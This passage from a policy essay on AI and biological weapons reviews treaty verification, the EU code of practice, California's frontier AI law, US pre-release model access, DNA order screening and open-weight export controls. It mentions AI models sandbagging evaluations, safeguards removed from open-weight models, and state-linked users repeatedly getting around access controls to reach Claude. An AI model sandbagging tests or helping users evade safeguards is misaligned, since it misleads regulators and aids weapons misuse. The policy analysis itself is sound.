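The working group's experience supports Lewis's view that fewer countries would find it easier to agree. If each country independently had a 90% chance of accepting a text, five countries would all accept it 59% of the time, and 20 countries would do so 12% of the time. But countries don't decide independently, and it matters a great deal which ones object. Guthrie identifies Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned language about legally binding verification. Lewis wants the major nuclear powers at the table, so a smaller meeting would still include Russia and the United States.

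The historical evidence for his point about verification is even stronger than his article suggests. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. An agreement limiting what people do with AI would be even harder to check, because a server running a forbidden biology project looks like any other server.

Lewis is less convincing about the weapons. He calls them easy to create but hard to use, yet Aum Shinrikyo's failure and the low success rate in the Active Site trial suggest that they aren't easy to create. He also writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001. His example of a mistaken American attack, on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, concerned suspected chemical weapons work, though it does show how badly a government can misread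 a dual-use site.

Someone who releases a contagious pathogen may be infected too. That risk should deter most governments, but it is less likely to deter a suicidal attacker or an apocalyptic cult, which are among the actors that people worried about AI have in mind.

Lewis is probably right that the major powers won't soon agree to a broad treaty with serious verification. His conditions are much less of an obstacle to narrow measures, such as screening DNA orders. Countries could agree to screening without revealing military secrets or slowing their AI companies, and could check compliance by placing test orders. Each country that joined would gain some protection even if a rival stayed out.

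Better evidence might help with his first condition, a shared sense of the threat. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought AI already raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey is little evidence of what leaders in Beijing or Moscow think, and they have reason to distrust results from American companies. Scientists from several countries could run the same tests on the same models, which would be more persuasive and wouldn't require a treaty.

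### Laws for AI developers

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these legal duties.

The code names CBRN weapons as one of four risks that developers must always assess. This risk includes help that lets more people attempt an attack and help that makes an attack worse. The code lists question sets, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies among the suitable methods. Developers should also guard against sandbagging and usually involve independent evaluators. These methods cover most kinds of pre-release evidence, but the code doesn't require every method for every model, so a developer under time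 pressure can choose the quicker ones. The full results go to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders may learn little from them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The weapons risk it covers is that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon and so contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage.

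The California law also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This sets a baseline similar to the internet-only group in an uplift trial. It also prevents a developer from excusing a model's answers on the ground that a rival's model would give the same ones. That argument lets small increases in uplift accumulate from one release to the next. But the exclusion applies to information, and a model that finds, sorts and explains public information may help a novice a lot. A court might have to decide whether information scattered across a thousand papers is "substantially similar" in form to a single clear answer.

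The law lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds but requires them to publicly explain and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. The requirement would not have stopped Anthropic from redefining its threshold for novel weapons in 2026, though it does make it easier for critics such as Mowshowitz to challenge such changes.

Neither the EU code nor the California law fits the clearest cases of weapons work that Anthropic found. Missile guidance software isn't CBRN assistance, although the EU code also asks developers to consider other risks. The California law requires weapons-related incident reports only for harm that has already happened, so a company that stops a project early doesn't have to file one. Most of the shootings and bombings in which attackers consulted a chatbot also caused far fewer than 50 casualties.

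The US government asks AI developers for access to their models but does not ask for a particular test. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

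The 30-day period largely determines what evidence the government can collect. Officials could test the model with question sets, have specialists question it and perhaps repeat a planning trial. They couldn't run a laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which the practical work alone took eight weeks. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell what result would lead the government to object.

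Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for a firmer system in which the government, perhaps through CAISI, would review models and set safety standards as it does for other sensitive technologies. A compulsory system would need a published standard of evidence so that companies could know what would satisfy it.

### Rules for DNA orders

Rules on DNA orders apply later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. A 2024 US framework tied federal research funding to buying from companies that screen their orders, but the president ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it. Britain has voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed legal requirements in December 2025 as part of its planned Biotech Act.

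Rules on DNA synthesis screening need evidence about screening software and companies' checks on their customers, not about how well chatbots explain virology. The test of AI-redesigned proteins by Wittmann and colleagues is close to what a regulator would want. It also shows that requiring companies to screen orders isn't enough, because a company could comply using old software that misses new designs. Regulators could instead require companies to pass regular tests that include such designs.

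Screening has an advantage over rules for AI models because it works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight one or a textbook. UNIDIR reports that IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, offers companies free, open-source screening tools and a map of more than fifty sets of rules. Those tools should make compliance cheaper, though a dishonest buyer could still look for the weakest rules.

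| Rule | Legal force | Evidence it uses or asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Model tests, red-teaming, uplift studies, outside evaluation |
| California law | Binding on large developers | The developer's own risk assessments, in summary |
| 2026 US framework | Voluntary on paper | Government tests before release |
| DNA screening rules | Varies by country | Tests of screening software, customer checks |

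### Novices, states and last year's models

Most uplift trials test novices, but the weapons treaties bind states, so a trial like Active Site's provides almost no evidence on whether AI makes it easier for a government to break the BWC. Evidence about specialists is more relevant. It includes the phage designs, the expert exercises behind Anthropic's judgements on novel weapons, and the state-linked projects found on Claude. The chair of the BWC working group mentioned AI-designed viruses when he opened the August session.

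The BWC also obliges each member to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, places a similar duty on all countries. A trial that finds large uplift for novices is therefore relevant to these duties. It suggests that a country should review its laboratory security, DNA sales and rules for AI developers.

Computing power is easy to measure, and thresholds based on it work tolerably well for general chat models, but they can miss biological design tools, which are much smaller. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's 10²⁶. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that the EU should regulate it anyway. Lowering the threshold to include ESM3 would also include many chat models with no special ability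 in biology. A list of worrying functions, like the one used for RAND's index of biological tools, would be more precise but harder to apply.

The evidence also goes out of date faster than the rules. A government that used the Active Site trial to set policy for 2027 would be relying on results from models about two years old. A reassuring result may no longer hold, and an alarming one may concern a weakness in safeguards that the company has since fixed.

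The EU code and the California law partly avoid this by requiring a process without fixing a pass mark, so new tests can replace old ones without a new law. But regulators give up much of their control over what counts as dangerous. They could regain some of it by funding regular laboratory trials of the kind Righetti suggests, and they could set rules with the next few models in mind.

### How much to publish

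Researchers argued about publishing dangerous results long before chatbots. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams to leave details out of papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Officials had no workable system for sharing those details with the scientists who needed them, which was one difficulty with the request. The board reversed itself the next year after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared.

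Wittmann and colleagues published the main results of their DNA screening study openly and had IBBIS decide who could see the sensitive data and software. This seems a sensible compromise, although it makes one organisation responsible for judging applicants, and scientists it doesn't know may wait longer or be refused.

The conflict between openness and security in AI evaluations is often exaggerated. To check an uplift trial, readers need to know how many people took part, what the control group could use, whether the safeguards were on, how the graders scored the work and how uncertain the result is. None of this helps an attacker, who would want the questions, the best answers and the methods that got past refusals. Policymakers don't need those details. Companies therefore deserve some scepticism when they cite security as the reason for omitting the size of a control group.

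Secrecy sometimes prevents outsiders from checking the findings, as with secret question sets. It also limits how governments can use Anthropic's biology cases, because the company withheld the countries and institutions involved, which another government would need to know to raise a concern under the Biological Weapons Convention. Some officials may know more, but the other members of the convention have to trust the public account.

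The dispute now extends to the data used to train biological models. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Oxford and other universities have warned about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility, because training a model on them could make it easier to create a dangerous pathogen. The same data help scientists track outbreaks and design vaccines, so a general ban on sharing them would hinder that work. Controlling access to only the small share that describes the most dangerous traits is easier to defend, provided that someone first shows that leaving this share out of training weakens a model. The work on Evo did not settle that question.

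### Open-weight models and export controls

Both sides of the debate over open-weight models appeal to marginal risk. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence. This advice was reasonable when published trials had shown no clear effect. Later trials have shown larger gains on desk-based tasks, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so the advice should be reconsidered.

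The most informative results for arms control and security policy come from models tested without safeguards, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Anthropic's planning trial with Claude Opus 4 gives a rough idea of how much help an equally capable open-weight model would provide. The trial can't show that releasing such a model would cause an attack, but supporters of open release can't rebut the results by citing how often the hosted version refuses.

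These trials don't measure the benefits of open models. Universities and small companies can study and adapt such models cheaply, and biologists can use them without an American company's permission. A government considering a restriction would have to estimate those benefits too, and consider that the restriction wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model.

A January 2025 US rule would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, partly out of concern that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone could download, and the government rescinded it that May. Export limits on advanced chips may slow the training of large foreign models, but they do much less to restrict biological design tools.

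Anthropic's misuse cases contain evidence for both sides of the debate over access controls. Scientists and weapons developers in restricted countries went to considerable trouble to reach Claude, which suggests that they valued it and would lose something under tighter controls. But they also got in repeatedly, and some had other models ready, so controls probably delay such users more than they stop them. Whether the delay justifies the burden on ordinary scientists in the same countries depends on how governments use the time, and Lewis makes a fair point that unilateral export controls can't replace an agreement.
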